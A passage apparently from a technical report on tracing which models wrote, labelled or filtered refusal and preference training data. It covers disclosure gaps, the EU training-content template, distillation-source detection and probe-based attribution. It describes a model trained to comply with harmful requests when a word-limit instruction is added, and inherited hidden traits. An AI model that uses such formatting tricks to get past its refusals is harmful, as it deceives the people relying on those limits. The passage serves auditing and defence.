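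Some of the omissions would mislead anyone looking for an unrelated judge. The main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant model, says that OpenAI models generated its training data. An appendix mentions further data from ScholarQA, a tool whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. A developer who read only the main text might pick Claude as a neutral judge. The classifier that selected mathematical web pages to train SmolLM3, a small open model, was itself trained on ratings by Llama 3 70B, but SmolLM3's model card doesn't mention Llama.

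Olmo 3 comes close to the arrangement that Li and colleagues warn about. Qwen3-32B wrote preferred answers for its preference data and also acted as a judge in reinforcement learning. According to the training scripts, it judged responses to prompts without a checkable answer, where a judge's preferences can matter most. Adhikesaven and colleagues didn't test whether this biased any of the Olmo models.

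In several cases, even the original developers hadn't known about the dependencies. The system can find only dependencies that someone has disclosed, so its counts are a minimum. They also can't be used to rank companies, because a model with few known dependencies may have a secretive developer.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

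In the template's section on synthetic data, the provider states whether it, or someone working for it, created data to train the model directly on another model's outputs. This explicitly includes distillation and AI feedback used for alignment. If so, the provider must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and give information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones.

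For behaviour-control data, the template leaves three large gaps:

- It exempts models that only clean or enrich data. A guard model that decides which refusals stay in the dataset would probably fall under this exemption, although it helps set the boundary.
- Public datasets belong in a different part of the form, even if a model wrote them. The provider has to name such a dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its kind. A few thousand refusals will never reach that share next to a copy of the web, so a general description is enough.
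- Nothing in the form asks what each model did, or in what proportion.

The AI Office (2025) noted during the consultation that rightsholders and campaign groups wanted information on both the generating model and its "data-cleaning standards". The template covers only the first. The European Commission calls it a "common minimal baseline", and its main purpose is to help people exercise legal rights such as copyright. A developer who wants to know what a target model may have inherited needs a more detailed record.

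| Part of the record | What to write down | What it can explain later |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Who wrote them, and who sorted them into harmful and harmless | A borrowed boundary in responses that the target wrote itself |
| Responses | The author of each one, its exact version and pretrained weights, and any instructions it received | Inherited style, acted examples and hidden traits |
| Labels | Who chose or scored the answers, with which rubric, or whether authorship fixed the label | Shortcuts, and judges that share the labeller's taste |
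| Filter | The guard model and version, the rule, and the number of rejections on each side of the boundary | Missing cases where the source or the guard had trouble |
| Later changes | Any rewriting or translation, and the model that did it | A second author whose name is nowhere else |

Each response needs a record of which model wrote it, because a list of the models behind a whole dataset can't show whether authorship predicts the labels. The record should include the model's version, since models under one name can refuse very differently, as OpenAI's did between 2024 and 2026. It should also include the instructions the model was given, which are easy to lose because methods like THINKSAFE remove them before training. If orca_dpo_pairs had included a record like this, later users wouldn't have disagreed about which models wrote it.

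### Tracing a source without a record

Without provenance records, an outsider can look for signs of the source model in the target's behaviour. Inherited grammatical habits give some clues, but *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from comparing the target with an earlier version of itself.

Their method collects text from several candidate source models. For each candidate $k$, it measures how surprising the text $y_k$ is to the target $S$ and to the earlier version $R$, using the average loss per token, $\ell$:

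$$s_k=\ell_R(y_k)-\ell_S(y_k)$$

The candidate with the largest $s_k$ is the likeliest source. Suppose DeepSeek's text has a loss of 0.80 under the earlier version and 0.60 under the target, while Llama's has losses of 0.50 and 0.45. Llama's text is more probable under the target, but it may just be easier for any model to predict. The loss fell by 0.20 on DeepSeek's text and by only 0.05 on Llama's, which points to DeepSeek. Comparing against the earlier version solves the problem that made Wadhwa and colleagues' simple comparison of probabilities fail.

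Rawat and colleagues tested the method on 19 students that they had trained on mathematical answers from one of three sources. It identified the right source from four candidates for all 19. Choosing the candidate whose text the student assigned the highest probability was right for only two. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the source for seven public models, although the researchers didn't know the prompts behind some of them.

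The signal appears early in training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on one source at a time and checked it after every 16 examples. After 32 examples, the true source ranked first for each of the three sources. The first 16 had left the weights unchanged because training started at a near-zero learning rate, so one effective update was enough. However, the model had seen only those 32 examples in this training, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could detect 32 borrowed refusals among 40,000 other examples.

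The method assumes that one source wrote the responses, that supervised fine-tuning on them was the last stage of training, and that the investigator can obtain token probabilities from the target and a suitable earlier version. When these conditions fail, so can the result:

- With only DeepSeek-R1's final answers to compare, and not its reasoning, the method never identified R1. Many commercial models hide their reasoning.
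- When the source had followed an unusual prompt template that the investigator didn't know, the method was right for two students out of four. Showing the candidates a few of the student's answers raised this to three.
- A poor reference can ruin the comparison. For one instruction-tuned Llama student with GPT-OSS as its source, using a version without instruction tuning as the reference reduced accuracy from 100% to zero.
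- If another model rewrote the data, nobody knows whether the method would point to the original author, the rewriter or neither.

Determining whether any of the candidates was a model's source is harder than picking the most likely one, and requires a threshold for how far ahead the top candidate must be. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold without examples from one source and then tested on that source's students, accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 82.9% when they set it with examples from every source. When the true source was removed from the candidates, the method wrongly identified another model as the source in 5 of 19 cases.

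The researchers also applied the method to models of unknown origin. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely source for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and placed OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ near the top for DeepSeek-R1. They treat these results as preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another. Tracing also identifies only models that wrote the data, so it may miss a labeller or guard model that shaped the data without leaving any text in it.

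Fingerprints in a model's text may also help show whether another model was trained on it. A provider can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its model's text and look for it in other models, but Rawat and colleagues note that later training can often weaken or remove it. They also found an accidental fingerprint in o1's use of unusual Unicode characters. Models trained on o1's output show measurable signs of this, but several Gemma models that should have had no contact with o1 showed weaker signs too.

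### From a behaviour back to the examples

A developer who has the training data can start from something the target does wrong. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Goodfire, 2026) took this approach with OLMo 2 7B. Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

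The method uses activations from the model as it was before preference training. It takes the difference in activations between the harmful answer and the refusal, averaged across 150 requests, and compares it with the difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair. If the two differences point in nearly the same direction, the pair is a suspected cause of the behaviour. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

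Goodfire then retrained the model to test whether the suspect pairs had caused the harmful behaviour. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78% but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Both changes slightly increased over-refusal. Ranking the data cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge. The two more expensive methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

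The data also recorded which of 20 models had written each answer. Dropping every pair with an answer from the four models ranked most suspicious reduced the behaviour by 84%. This is weaker evidence against particular sources than it appears, because the four ways of ranking the models each picked a different set of four, and the 84% comes from the set that worked best. Dropping four models would also remove about 37% of the pairs if all 20 had contributed equally, compared with 8% for the filter.

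The scoring may have been a bigger problem than the writers. GPT-4o scored the answers, and each pair accepted the highest-scoring one, so compliant answers won in these pairs because its rubric favoured them. Goodfire describes the pairs as mislabelled, which is fair for some of them, but one of the top five is a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many developers would allow. The method can find the examples that taught a behaviour, but someone still has to notice the behaviour first and decide whether it was wrong.

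### An order for the tests

An audit of new behaviour-control data can begin before any training with the source-only baseline, which is the easiest test to run. If the baseline scores well above chance, the easiest fix is usually to have each author write examples on both sides. A score at chance doesn't rule out subtler shortcuts, and the baseline can't detect misplaced boundaries or hidden traits.

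The next test swaps the model that wrote the data and keeps the prompts, instructions, number of examples and training settings fixed. It is the most direct test of a source effect, but also one of the most compute-intensive. Testing three source models with three random seeds each takes nine training runs, and several seeds are needed because over-refusal varied so much between seeds in López-Ávila and colleagues' tests. The swap takes far less compute for a probe or a steering vector, since the target model only has to be run on the new text.

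Filters can spoil this comparison unnoticed, because a guard model may reject responses to different prompts for each author, so the remaining prompts no longer match. Keeping only the prompts on which every author passed restores the match but removes the hardest cases, so the results are worth reporting both with and without this restriction. Swapping authors will also miss the effects of any traits they all share, and they may share many if they all learned from GPT-4. A swap might reveal a hidden trait only if one author shares the target's pretrained weights, another does not, and the test measures that trait.

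Testing on a held-out author checks whether a detector or a trained judge has learned the concept or the habits of whoever wrote its training data. The developer trains on examples from all but one author, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for each author. This is Fomin's test with authors in place of datasets. A drop in accuracy can also mean that the new author followed another definition or wrote harder examples. Geva and colleagues' check, which moves a few of those examples into the training set, can rule out greater difficulty. The test needs at least three authors with different histories, and it can pass a bad detector if all the authors used the same tricks, as GPT-4 and the crowd workers did.

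Boundary pairs, such as a factual question about a policy and a request for propaganda on the same subject, test where the target model starts refusing. One easy way to find useful cases is to send a large set of prompts to several possible source models and keep those on which they disagree. People then decide which requests the target should refuse. If changing the source model shifts the target's answers to these prompts towards the new source's own decisions, the boundary has transferred. This search misses cases that every model gets wrong and subjects that nobody included in the prompts. Most of the effort is human time, and halving the uncertainty in a refusal rate takes four times as many prompts.

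The judge for all of these trained models should be unrelated to the target, the source, the labeller and the guard model. If the records don't show whether it is, the developer can use two judges from different families to compare students trained on data from two author models, then calculate the preference leakage score. This doubles the amount of judging but requires no extra training. It won't reveal errors that both judges share, so people should also label a few hundred of the answers. The developer can also use those labels for the context-dependent correction that worked best for Li and colleagues.
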